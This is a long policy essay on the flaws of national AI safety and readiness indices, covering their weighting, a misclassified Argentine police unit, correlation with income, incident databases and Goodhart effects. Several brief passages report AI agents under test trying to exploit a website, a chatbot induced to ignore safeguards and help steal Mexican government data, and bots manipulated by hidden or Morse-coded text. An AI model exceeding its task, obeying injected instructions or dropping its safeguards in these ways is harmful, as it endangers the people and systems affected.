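Only the *Global Index for AI Safety* is designed to score something close to national AI safety readiness. The index states that it is meant to help each country recognise its own deficiencies, not to divide countries into "paragons or laggards". Its published results nevertheless include a chart of all 40 countries ranked by total score.

The method follows the AGILE Index, which averages dimensions into pillars and pillars into a total. If the safety index does the same, each item has this share of the total:

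| Pillar | What earns points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | A high score in ITU's cybersecurity index | 8.3% |
| | Few reported AI incidents | 8.3% |
| National institutions | An AI safety institute, network, laboratory or consortium | 16.7% |
| Governance instruments | Laws related to AI safety | 8.3% |
| | Technical and policy frameworks | 8.3% |
| Research | Papers on AI safety | 8.3% |
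| | Patents on AI safety | 8.3% |
| International participation | Taking part in ten summits, statements and dialogues | 16.7% |
| Existential safety | Government plans | 10.0% |
| | Grades of the country's AI companies | 6.7% |

The published American score of 76.0 fits equally weighted pillars well. The United States would average 76.0 if it had full marks on four pillars, half marks for its environment (near-perfect on ITU's index, but with the worst incident record) and about 6 out of 100 for existential safety.

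Having an institute counts twice as much as having a law because it is the only dimension in its pillar. This weighting may be unintentional.

The index also counts cybersecurity law twice, once through ITU's score and again in its separate list of AI safety laws, which its builders acknowledge consists mostly of cybersecurity and online-safety laws. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats, and the South African entry is a cybercrime bill from 2017, when few legislators had heard of the risks the index is about. The index lists no law for Italy, France or the Netherlands, although the European Union's AI Act applies in all three. The Act had been in force for six months when the index came out, and it includes safety duties for developers of the most capable models. The summary also names New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a technical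 framework, but the appendix shows no law for New Zealand and shows both for Singapore.

Reported incidents lower a country's score, and the builders explain that a low score on this pillar means "more governance pressure". Pressure is reasonable to measure, but it is a form of exposure. Subtracting it from readiness means that Veldia would look less prepared if its newspapers began covering AI accidents more thoroughly. The World Internet Conference's assessment instead rewards a published record of handling an incident.

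The participation pillar counts attendance and signatures. Some signatures are government commitments, such as the declaration that countries signed at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Others come from individuals, and a country gets credit if its scientists or other public figures signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about the danger of extinction. Mexico and New Zealand each have one tick, from the same ministerial statement in Seoul. Poland also has one, from a professor's signature on the *Statement on AI Risk*, but it's hard to see how that makes its government better prepared.

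The existential safety pillar covers the prevention of AI disasters that threaten humanity's survival. Government planning for this makes up 60% of the pillar, and the index's builders found none in any of the 40 countries. The other 40% comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its 2024 grades for existential safety strategy were D+ for Anthropic, D for Google DeepMind, D− for OpenAI, and F for xAI, Meta and China's Zhipu AI.

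Every government scored zero, so only the company grades can separate countries on this pillar. The other 37 countries have no graded company and score zero. If an F earns no points, China also scores zero, and the pillar only distinguishes the United States and the United Kingdom from everyone else. Veldia, which has no advanced AI developer, could write the world's best plan for surviving an AI disaster and still score no more than 60. A country that hosts an advanced AI developer arguably has more to worry about, yet it can earn extra points from a company with a D.

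The British points depend on whether Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company, counts as British. If a D is worth a quarter of full marks, as on the usual American scale, DeepMind's D adds about 1.7 points to the British total, which is only 1.9 points above China's. The index is also inconsistent about where the company belongs, since it gives the United Kingdom no credit for the company safety commitments that Google signed at the 2024 Seoul summit.

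The zeros are defensible because they show that all 40 governments lack a plan. Scoring governments relative to one another could have given the least unprepared country full marks, and any such ranking would have been less informative.

### The Argentine police unit

According to the index, nine of the 40 countries have a national AI safety institution. Eight of them rank first through eighth. The ninth, Argentina, ranks 13th with 27.9 points, just above Italy with 27.7. Its institution is the "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security".

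The founding document, the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024), shows that this is a police unit. It belongs to the security ministry's cybercrime directorate, and representatives of the federal police and security forces staff it. Its mission is to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime by using AI. The resolution lists eleven functions, which include:

- patrolling social media and the dark web
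- scanning live security-camera footage for wanted people with facial recognition
- predicting future crimes from records of past ones
- patrolling large areas with drones and defusing explosives with robots
- building profiles of suspects

One of the unit's functions does concern security in the sense used here, which is to look for unusual patterns on computer networks and detect attacks before they happen. None of its functions involves testing AI systems, investigating accidents that AI causes, or restricting dangerous models. The Ministerio de Seguridad also stated that the measure required no spending.

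This was easy to find out. The law firm Marval's *The Ministry of Security Creates Unit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security* (2024) explained the unit's purpose in English about five months before the index appeared. By then seven organisations, including the Argentine human rights group CELS and Amnesty International's Argentine branch, had formally asked the ministry for details in *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (CELS, 2024). The index's own link for the entry leads to a government page about tools for fighting cybercrime. The most likely explanation for the mistake is that Spanish uses one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, so someone matching titles could easily assume that a unit for "AI applied to security" was a counterpart of the British institute.

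Argentina's rank depends heavily on the entry for its police unit. The index credits Argentina with none of the ten international activities, no law, no technical framework and no graded company. With six equally weighted pillars, its total of 27.9 means 167 points across them. At most 100 of these can come from the governance environment, and Argentina published too few safety papers to be among the 20 countries the builders show separately, so most of the remaining 67 must come from the police unit. If the unit earned full marks, removing it would leave Argentina with 11.2, the lowest score of all 40 countries. If it earned half marks, removing it would drop Argentina to about 35th.

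Italy signed or joined four of the ten activities, and the index's database contains 810 of its safety papers. Few people who read both countries' files would conclude that Argentina was better prepared than Italy.

The other eight entries are mostly what they appear to be, but the one error shows how sensitive the ranking is. The 28 countries from Argentina down to Peru lie within 12.1 points of each other, and a single yes can be worth up to 16.7 points. The index lists every institution and law by name with a link, which made the error easy to catch.

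### Do the scores add anything to national wealth?

AI scores might largely repeat what is already known about which countries are rich and digitally advanced. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues compared five measures, mostly using a sample of about 149 countries: Oxford's 2023 index, the IMF's index, a composite they built from Stanford University data, the UN's e-government index, and broadband subscriptions per 100 people.

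The five measures had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. This statistic shows how closely a set of measures move together. If each has the same spread, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of measures and r is the average correlation between them. With five measures, an alpha of 0.93 means an average correlation of about 0.73. The researchers also found that one weighted combination of the five, called the first principal component, accounted for about 76% of all the variation.

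Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues interpret the common factor as national AI capacity. It could equally be general digital development, because two of the five measures are not specific to AI. If the number of broadband lines correlates with a country's AI readiness score, the simplest explanation is that both reflect how modern the country's infrastructure and administration are.

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.47 among five well-known indices, and only 0.33 when it added the AGILE and Responsible AI indices. The Responsible AI index had a correlation of −0.44 with Stanford's tool, which mostly tracks research and industry and covers only 36 countries, none of them in Latin America. But the Oxford and IMF indices, which both cover most of the world, had a correlation of 0.93. As with the cybersecurity indices, much of the agreement probably comes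 from easy comparisons between rich and poor countries.

Levy Yeyati also tested how well income predicts each score. The regressions used the logarithm of GDP per person and an allowance for being in Latin America or the Caribbean:

| Index | Extra points for a country twice as rich | Variation explained by income and region |
|---|---|---|
| IMF AI Preparedness | 4.7 | 43% |
| Oxford AI Readiness | 4.9 | 39% |
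| Responsible AI | 5.6 | 36% |
| AGILE | 2.2 | 33% |
| Stanford AI Vibrancy | 1.0, indistinguishable from zero | 3% |

These results need some care. The notes to one chart give 308 observations for the IMF's index, which covers 174 countries, so the data apparently include some countries more than once. If the regressions used the same data, the estimates look more certain than they are, although the percentages should be roughly right. Also, most of the scores come from editions before 2025.

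Even so, income and region leave more than half of the variation unexplained, and they can't account for the close agreement between the Oxford and IMF indices. If the figures are accurate and refer to the same countries, the two indices would still correlate at 0.88 or more after removing everything that income and region explain. The indices have something besides wealth in common. It might be AI readiness, or the quality of a country's officials and networks, which both indices include.

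### A test beyond income

To find out, a researcher could first predict each country's AI score from facts that aren't about AI:

score = a + b × log(income) + c × broadband + d × government effectiveness + residual

The residual is what the index adds beyond income, broadband and government effectiveness. If Veldia scores 66 and countries that match it on all three average 61, its residual is +5, but it is unclear whether those five points mean anything.

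The residuals might be noise. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that scorers' errors have a standard deviation of 5, and that the three background facts explain 85% of the variance in scores. Errors then make up 25/400 of the variance in the raw scores, or about 6%. The residuals have a variance of only 60, so errors make up 25/60 of it, or about 42%. A few mistakes like the Argentine one hardly affect a comparison of Denmark with Chad, but they could distort a comparison of countries at the same level of development, which is the comparison that would justify a separate AI index.

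A sensible check is therefore to compare the residuals of two AI indices that have different builders and use different evidence. If countries with positive residuals on one also tend to have them on the other, the indices are measuring something real. The same comparison can then be made with an index unrelated to AI, such as one for road safety. If the AI residuals match the road safety residuals just as closely, they reflect good administration in general, or a habit of publishing documents in English, and have little to do with AI.

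The last step is to test whether the residuals predict how countries later cope with something specific to AI. Researchers have barely begun to do this. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues followed countries from 2019 to 2023 and tested whether a rise in AI readiness came before improvements in digital government, and whether anything changed after a country adopted its first national AI strategy. The effects were small and statistically uncertain. This is only mild evidence against giving points for strategies, because few governments write an AI strategy to improve their broadband or online forms, and four years is a short time.

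### Which weaknesses have carried over

The AI indices have inherited most of the weaknesses of the cybersecurity indices, though not all:

| Weakness of the cybersecurity indices | Verdict | Evidence from the AI indices |
|---|---|---|
| Documents stand in for ability | Recurs | AGILE gives full marks on one indicator if a strategy addresses ethics |
| High scores offset low ones | Recurs | AGILE averages its pillars, and the safety index appears to |
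| Scores follow general development | Recurs | The Oxford and IMF scores rise with income and with each other |
| Editions are hard to compare | Recurs | Oxford changed its central question and went from 40 indicators to 69 |
| Exposure is missing | Worse in two indices | AGILE and the safety index subtract reported incidents from readiness |
| Governments describe themselves | Partly corrected | Outside researchers collect most of the evidence |
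| No evidence counts as zero | Partly corrected | AGILE fills gaps from a country's other scores |
| Rich countries bunch at the top | Corrected, with a catch | The safety index gives Belgium 17.1 and the United States 76.0 |

A wide spread of scores (last row) is useful only if the differences between countries are real. Denmark ranks 37th of 40 in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, but has the highest resilience score among the 195 countries in Oxford's index. The two measure different things, and Oxford's is nearly a year newer. Still, a Danish minister asking whether the country is ready for the dangers of AI could find support for either answer. Scores also still bunch together on single indicators. All 40 countries in the AGILE Index have published a national AI strategy, so that indicator no longer separates any of them.

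Using outside researchers stops governments from inflating their own scores, but it favours countries whose documents are easy to find and read. Levy Yeyati argues that Latin American countries lose points because they document much of their work, including Uruguay's digital services, in Spanish or Portuguese. In the regressions, countries in the region scored about 9 points lower on Oxford's index than others with the same income, which is equally consistent with this bias and with the region being less ready.

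AGILE treats missing data more leniently than the ITU, which scores it as zero. If a country has no survey data on trust in AI, AGILE estimates the missing score from the previous year's figure or from the country's scores on related items. That is tolerable for public opinion but would be rash for security, where gaps are less likely to be accidental.

AGILE's treatment of law is better than that of the earlier safety index. A general AI law in force earns 100 points, a draft that the public can read earns 50, and a mere plan to legislate earns nothing. A country also gets full credit for a regional law that it applies, which deals with the omission of the EU's AI Act. But these are still points for documents. The United States fell from first place to second in 2025, behind China, mainly because it had repealed an executive order on AI. The repeal was a real change in policy, though nothing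 in the score shows whether American AI systems became any less safe. (Chinese public bodies funded the index. That is worth knowing when China comes first, but Levy Yeyati reports that the British and American builders of two other indices place China second.)

AI indices also have some new weaknesses. Cybersecurity experts have had decades to agree on what an incident response team is, while builders of AI indices have to decide what counts as an AI safety institution when governments use the same words for different things. Companies also matter more, because a handful of firms hold much of the ability to make advanced AI systems safe, and builders have no agreed way to credit that ability to a country. Indices have also begun to use one another's results. The safety index includes ITU's scores and the Future of Life Institute's grades, so it repeats any errors in them, and readers are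 less likely to notice those errors there. Its builders also used keywords and an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to decide which papers were about safety. That is probably the only practical way to sort so many papers, but it adds another judgement that outsiders can't easily repeat.

Simple mistakes remain a risk with so much data. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores and rankings in December 2025 and replaced them in January. Before the correction, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the Philippines had climbed to 49th. The corrected table ranks it 43rd. The correction also moved South Korea from eighth to fifth and Taiwan from 26th to 31st. To its credit, Oxford Insights disclosed the error in the new report, but newspapers had already reported a climb that depended partly on faulty data and partly on a new set of questions.

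Zeng Yi and Levy Yeyati have both moved away from a single league table. Zeng's latest assessment has no totals, and in November 2025 Levy Yeyati proposed an Adaptive AI Readiness Index that would vary with a country's priorities. By March 2026, the peer-reviewed version, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026) from the Inter-American Development Bank, described the proposal as a scorecard.

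## What outcomes an AI security score could be tested against

Even if a research group scored every country's AI security without mistakes like the Argentine one, it would still have to compare the scores with an outcome to show that they were right. Candidates include successful attacks on AI systems, losses from attacks that use AI, and recovery times. A score could predict one of these and not the others, and for most of them nobody yet has figures that are comparable between countries.

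### Counts of news stories

The largest source is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 19,533 records on 2 December 2026, up from about 14,557 in the spring. An incident is an event in which AI led to harm, and a hazard is one in which AI could plausibly lead to harm.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automated process. A news platform processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model reads three articles about each event and fills in details such as the country. The software adds new articles to an event for four days, after which it is likely to treat later articles as a separate event.

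The monitor's count can be much higher than the number of actual incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching records for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

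The country labels are also unreliable. One record from 1 December 2026, labelled United Kingdom, combines a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network with a real breach of Canadian government networks. The Canadian breach also has its own record under Canada. The British total therefore includes an incident whose only British part was a test without a victim. On the same day, the monitor listed a hazard for Denmark because its central bank had warned about AI and financial stability, and one for the United Kingdom because a regulator had told banks to prepare for AI that could break encryption. Well-prepared governments issue such warnings, but here they make a country's record look worse. Some records involve no harm at all, such as one the OECD listed in June about a retinal implant that had restored part of a blind patient's sight in China.

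A country's incident count for a past year can also change later. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, which lowers countries' scores for reported incidents, showed 7,979 incidents worldwide for 2024, with data only up to October. The World Internet Conference later reported about 2,700 incidents and hazards for the whole of 2024, using the same OECD monitor. The OECD had changed its method in November 2024 and begun to reclassify older events, which probably explains most of the difference. A researcher testing the same scores against the same year's incidents could therefore get a different result by downloading the data later.

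The World Internet Conference counted about 4,600 records in 2025 and more than that in the first eight months of 2026, but it warns that growth in records is not the same as growth in harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. It says the second effect is probably much larger. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise finds that coverage of some themes is shrinking relative to others.

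Newspapers in different countries also choose different stories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sampled AI news from six countries and found that malicious actors featured in 31% of the American articles and 39% of the Australian ones. If both countries suffered equally from malicious use and published equally many AI stories, a count of articles would make malicious use look about a quarter more common in Australia.

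### Records that people check

Editors at the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, review each submission and try to give each event one number, which removes many duplicates. The numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. But national totals depend on who submits reports and where the editors look. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by May, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read about an incident by chance and send in the article.

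A single search of the local press can raise a country's incident count. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of manipulated election videos led him to search the local press for earlier incidents. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes similar searches of Balkan media. These searches improve the database as a record of what has happened, but make it less suitable for comparing countries, at least until someone searches every other country's press as thoroughly.

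Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an AI harm must pass through before it appears in an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Because the losses compound, if each filter lets through 80% of incidents in one country and 60% in another, the database will hold about 26% of the first country's incidents and 5% of the second's.

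Incident databases probably capture a larger share of AI incidents in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, using three repositories that rely mainly on English-language reporting. It adds that harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event.

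Safety testing can cause some of the recorded incidents. In Incident 1828, AI agents that a testing firm was evaluating tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. A country that tests more AI systems may have more such accidents, and will probably hear about more of them.

### Reports required by law

Compulsory reports should be better, because they don't depend on a journalist's interest. The best example is the US requirement that companies report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles to the federal road safety agency. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that the vehicles' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. An AI security score needs similar outcome data, backed by a legal duty to report and a reasonable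 measure of exposure.

Nothing comparable exists for AI security. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports specifically about AI incidents, and New York's takes effect in 2027. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. The reports go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them. The two American laws cover only a handful of developers and very serious events, and they don't require public disclosure either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incidents that developers keep in internal databases.

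Even if authorities published the reports, national totals would still depend on each country's reporting law. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) describes India as having no comprehensive AI law and significant gaps in its existing rules. Comparing official reports would therefore make India look safer than an EU country with the same number of failures. Comparing EU members only with each other would avoid much of this problem, though some authorities may enforce the reporting duty more strictly than others.

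### Fraud losses and compromised systems

Money lost to fraud is easier to add up than "incidents", and insurers and finance ministries already care about it. The figures come from victims, banks and police. The share that involves AI is hard to identify, because people tricked on the phone often can't tell whether the caller's voice was cloned.

In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei charged 57 people over a romance scam that had allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 people. The scheme began in 2022, so some of these losses will enter the record of AI fraud four years late. A country whose police never caught the gang would record lower losses. A researcher could reduce this problem by counting all impersonation fraud, with or without AI, since a well-prepared country should be able to limit both. But differences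 in how victims report fraud would remain, and changes in ordinary fraud could hide the effect of AI.

Compromises of AI systems come closest to what an AI security score should predict, but data on them are the scarcest. In Atherton's list for May to July, only 11 of the 148 incidents fall under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those were accidents. In one attack, somebody reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. In another, somebody reportedly hid text in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. The discovery of the hidden text probably reflects well on Brazil, but it makes the country look worse in a count of incidents.

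Attacks that use AI against ordinary systems are hardly easier to count. Mengesha and colleagues examined whether AI-enabled breaches of large financial firms had become more common. The telecoms company Verizon, which collects breach data from investigators and insurers worldwide, recorded 117 breaches of large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next, while its total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall among large firms mostly to noise and to changes in who supplied the data. No source recorded how many of the breaches involved AI, so they declined to say whether AI-enabled breaches were rising or falling. Without such data, ranking countries by AI-enabled breaches is also some way off.

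### Harm that crosses borders

Even with perfect records, researchers would have to decide which country each incident belongs to. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the strongest models, but people everywhere use them, including for attacks. *Whose Risks Count?* found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. If researchers assigned incidents to the developer's country, the United States would have a very poor record however good its defences were.

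Atherton's earlier roundup includes a case from Mexico, in which someone reportedly got Anthropic's Claude to ignore its safeguards and help steal sensitive government data. At least two sets of defences failed, those of the Mexican agencies and of Anthropic, an American company. The attacker's home country, wherever that was, might also have prevented the theft.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* gave Mexico 21.1 points and the United States 76.0. The theft supports the index if a researcher assigns it to Mexico, where the harm occurred, because a low-scoring country was harmed. Assigning it to the United States counts against the index, which gives that country credit for Anthropic's safety grade. The test result therefore depends on which country the researcher chooses, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

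A sensible compromise is to record both countries and test each score only against what that country controls. Mexico's score should predict how soon its agencies notice a theft and how much an intruder can reach, while the quality of Claude's safeguards should be used to test the American score. This would also be fairer to Veldia, which can do little about how easily criminals can use other people's models.

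The problem of place also weakens any correlation researchers might find. Suppose countries' own readiness explains 9% of the variation in their losses, and attackers, exposure and foreign companies explain the rest. The correlation between readiness and losses then has a magnitude of 0.3 (the square root of 0.09). If the published score correlates with true readiness at 0.6, and recorded losses correlate with true losses at 0.7, the observed correlation will have an average magnitude of only about 0.13 (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7), assuming the errors are unrelated.

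### How many countries a test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size r (the study's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of countries needed is roughly

n = 3 + (2.80 / F)², where F = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

F is the correlation after a conversion that gives it a nearly bell-shaped error of 1 / √(n − 3). The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for passing the 5% test, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. For r = 0.2, F is 0.203 and n is 194. Each control variable, such as income or exposure, requires about one more country.

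| Countries compared | Number | Smallest correlation detectable | With four control variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU's cybersecurity index | 194 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| EU members | 27 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| World Internet Conference's assessment | 24 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.13 would require nearly 500 countries. A study of 24 countries would miss a correlation as strong as the pandemic index's −0.39 more than half the time. Small studies also exaggerate the correlations they detect. With 24 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so if the true correlation is 0.2, every significant result will be at least double the true value.

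These figures assume that harm is common enough to vary smoothly between countries. Catastrophes are a much worse test, even if none are hidden. Suppose 20 of 40 countries have high scores, and a high score halves the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes is two among the low scorers and one among the high scorers. The high scorers would still, by chance, suffer at least as many as the low scorers about 39% of the time. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take roughly 68 catastrophes, or about 230 years at this rate.

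Researchers would learn no more from a clean record. Ten years without a catastrophe in any of the 40 countries would still be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 0.75% per country. If people lost control of an AI system in a way that harmed every country at once, researchers would have only one event and little basis for comparing countries. So they can't use incident records to validate the part of a score that covers the worst risks.

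### Testing performance instead

A score could instead be tested against a staged attack, like the one an outside team would carry out in the proposed test of document-based scores. The attacker and the attack would then be the same everywhere.

**Timed exercises** are the most familiar source of outcomes to test a score against. In Locked Shields, a yearly exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, teams are scored on how well they defend simulated networks against live attacks. Finland won in 2022 and a joint Swedish and Icelandic team won in 2023. National performance can clearly be scored, but a joint team's score isn't a national one, and the performance of a country's best specialists may tell us little about how secure its local governments are. For AI, the World Internet Conference recorded whether exercises took place, not how well participants performed, and nobody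 seems to have published comparable national times for restoring a compromised AI system.

**Unannounced tests of reporting channels** are cheaper. A tester sends Veldia's AI incident channel a realistic report on a Sunday night, then measures how long someone takes to reply and warn the right agency. Trusted Introducer, a service that accredits cyber incident response teams, already checks whether its members react to test messages. No comparison of countries' AI channels seems to exist. One recent case suggests that tests should also check whether companies report incidents to the authorities, which a test that starts with a message to the police would miss. OpenAI allegedly did not alert Canadian police after ChatGPT flagged a user's violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026.

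**Patching speed** is how long a country's computers take to receive a security fix, and it can be measured by scanning the internet. In cybersecurity, a similar automatic measurement, antivirus use, predicted infections far better than ITU's score did. The method suits AI software that organisations run themselves, but not a model like ChatGPT, which only its developer can fix.

**Audits of evaluation bodies** would check whether a national AI institute can obtain the strongest models and test them properly. An auditor could take the ten most capable models of the past year and ask how many the institute had tested, how long it had to test them before release, and whether it could switch off the safeguards to see what the models could do. The British institute has published research covering more than 30 advanced systems, according to the World Internet Conference, so such testing is possible.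 Fewer than 40% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for this kind of adversarial testing. Published results describe the models but don't grade the institutes. An audit would have caught the Argentine police unit immediately. It would be unfair to small countries that companies refuse to deal with, unless it also gave credit for using another country's results.

Governments could game all four:

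| Test | How to game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timed exercise | Send the best team and rehearse the scenario | An outside referee picks the agency and the scenario |
| Reporting channel | Answer at once and then do nothing | Time the warning to the affected agency, not the reply |
| Patching speed | Block the scanner, so that unpatched computers disappear from the results | Scan from several places and compare with software makers' figures |
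| Evaluation audit | Accept access to a weakened model, or run easy tests | Check the model version and repeat a sample of the tests |

Performance tests make the shortage of countries less serious, though they don't remove it. A good readiness score might have a correlation of only 0.13 with losses, because so much else affects them. It should correlate far more strongly with performance in a well-run exercise. If that true correlation were 0.7, a study of 24 countries would detect it about 98% of the time, so failing to find one would count heavily against the score.

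Researchers would still have to show that doing well in exercises reduces real harm. They can do that by comparing organisations instead of countries. A few thousand hospitals and banks that have run the same exercise would be a much larger sample than the world's governments, and many would share a legal system, a language and a duty to report.

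## Whether published scores improve governments or only their scores

A score that predicts little could still be worth publishing if it pushes governments to act. If a poor result embarrassed Veldia's government into staffing its incident team at night, the country would be safer regardless of what the score measured. This argument holds only if governments respond to scores and their responses reduce harm. Research on business regulation provides good evidence that governments respond, but much less evidence that anyone benefits.

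### How a score can rise while readiness doesn't

People usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lange and colleagues apply it to cybersecurity indices. Once an index is well known, a government gains from looking ready, which is often much easier than being ready.

Suppose each country's score is its real readiness plus a bonus for good paperwork, and the two are unrelated. Readiness has a standard deviation of 10 points and the bonus has one of 5, so scores correlate with readiness at 0.89. Once the index becomes famous, some governments hire people to write documents for it and others don't, which raises the standard deviation of the bonus to 15. The correlation drops to 0.55, though no country's defences have changed. If every government had gained the same number of points from extra paperwork, scores would have been inflated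 but the correlation would still be 0.89, so gaming spoils a ranking mainly when some governments do more of it than others.

Whereas Goodhart's law concerns the measure, isomorphic mimicry concerns the state, which copies good practice in outward form only. Lange and colleagues take the term from the development researchers Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock. States can do this without any index, for instance to satisfy a donor, but an index that counts institutions adds a reward. A state can earn that reward without anyone lying. Veldia's AI security institute does exist, so an assessor who ticks the box is correct.

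Suppose Veldia's minister has €2 million a year to spend and three proposals on her desk:

| Proposal | Yearly cost | Points gained | Losses prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an AI security strategy and keep it up to date | €0.2 million | 3 | €0.1 million |
| Open a second institute | €1 million | 5 | €0.3 million |
| Staff the incident team at night | €2 million | 0 | €6 million |

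Funding the strategy and the institute would raise Veldia's score by 8 points and prevent €0.4 million of losses. Funding the night shift would prevent more losses but leave the score unchanged. The strategy and the institute would cost three times what they save, even if, as an aggregator might argue, parliament would never have provided the money without the ranking.

A better reply is that institutions that start with little capacity sometimes gain it later. Reformers can expand an institute with eleven staff, and a government can start enforcing a neglected law more easily than it can pass and enforce a new one. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from institutions that governments set up to raise a score.

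### A ranking that governments worked to climb

The best-documented case is the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked as many as 190 countries on how easy their rules made it for small and medium local firms to do business. The Bank ranked countries deliberately, and its staff wrote in 2005 that a single rank creates pressure to reform, since "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

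Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, collected 51 news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. Officials in half of those countries had publicly committed to reaching a particular rank. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th. Russia, which had been 120th in 2011, was aiming for 20th by 2018.

More than 50 governments had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 their countries made 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere, and rose by 11 places while the others fell by 13. But governments keen on reform may have been more likely to form a committee. The more revealing difference is in the gain per reform, which was about 1.03 places for countries with a committee and 0.55 for the rest. This suggests that the committees picked reforms the index rewarded, which may not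 have been the most useful ones.

The researchers also tested whether rules for starting a business became lighter once the Bank began ranking every country, in 2006. Two of four measures improved relative to their existing trends, with about 2% fewer procedures and 5% lower costs in the first year. Neither estimate is quite significant at the usual 5% level. The Bank had also published data for several years and a partial ranking in 2005, so the years before 2006 are not a clean baseline.

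Governments seem to have been right to worry about a bad rank. Doshi and colleagues described an unnamed country to 150 American investment professionals, who rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there. Some learned that it ranked 30th, some that it ranked 130th, and some heard nothing about its rank. Those told 30th gave ratings 1.13 points higher than those told 130th. But those told nothing also rated it 0.98 points higher than those told 130th, and the difference between 30th and no rank was too small to distinguish from chance. In this experiment, then, a bad rank did damage and a good one hardly helped. (The investors were answering a hypothetical question, and no money moved.)

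India shows how far a government may go to raise its ranking. Narendra Modi's government promised to lift the country from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after the announcement, officials published 46 proposals that followed the index's components almost exactly. India later climbed 30 places in a single year. The opposition politician Rahul Gandhi responded that the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier for them.

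Doshi and colleagues don't try to determine whether published scores improve governments or only their scores. They call themselves agnostic about the quality of the reforms and compare the problem to schools that teach to the test.

### Whether the reforms helped anyone

Six economists who reviewed the index for the Bank found little evidence on whether raising a country's score improves outcomes (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021, *Doing Business*). Most of the research that the Bank cited in support of its indicators showed that countries with better scores also had better outcomes at one point in time. Only one paper tested whether improving an indicator went with a later improvement in the outcome. Two of the Bank's own economists separately reviewed a decade of reforms that made it easier for tiny firms to register. Most of the reforms produced only a modest increase in registered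 firms, if any.

Across countries, expert estimates of how long it should take to start a business had almost no correlation with the times firms reported, much as in the African study that Ravallion cites. Some disagreement was inevitable because the two surveys asked somewhat different questions. Still, a government could cut the official number of days without knowing whether any firm waited less.

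The incentive sometimes did harm. Alfaro and colleagues report that some countries made easy technical changes to gain places, and that others rejected sound advice from the Bank's experts because it conflicted with the index, which gave higher scores for less regulation. World Bank IEG, the Bank's evaluation office, recognised the "powerful motivational effect" of such indicators but advised against making them explicit goals of the Bank's reform projects. The same lesson seems right for security, where governments can use an index to start discussing what is missing without treating the score as the definition of success.

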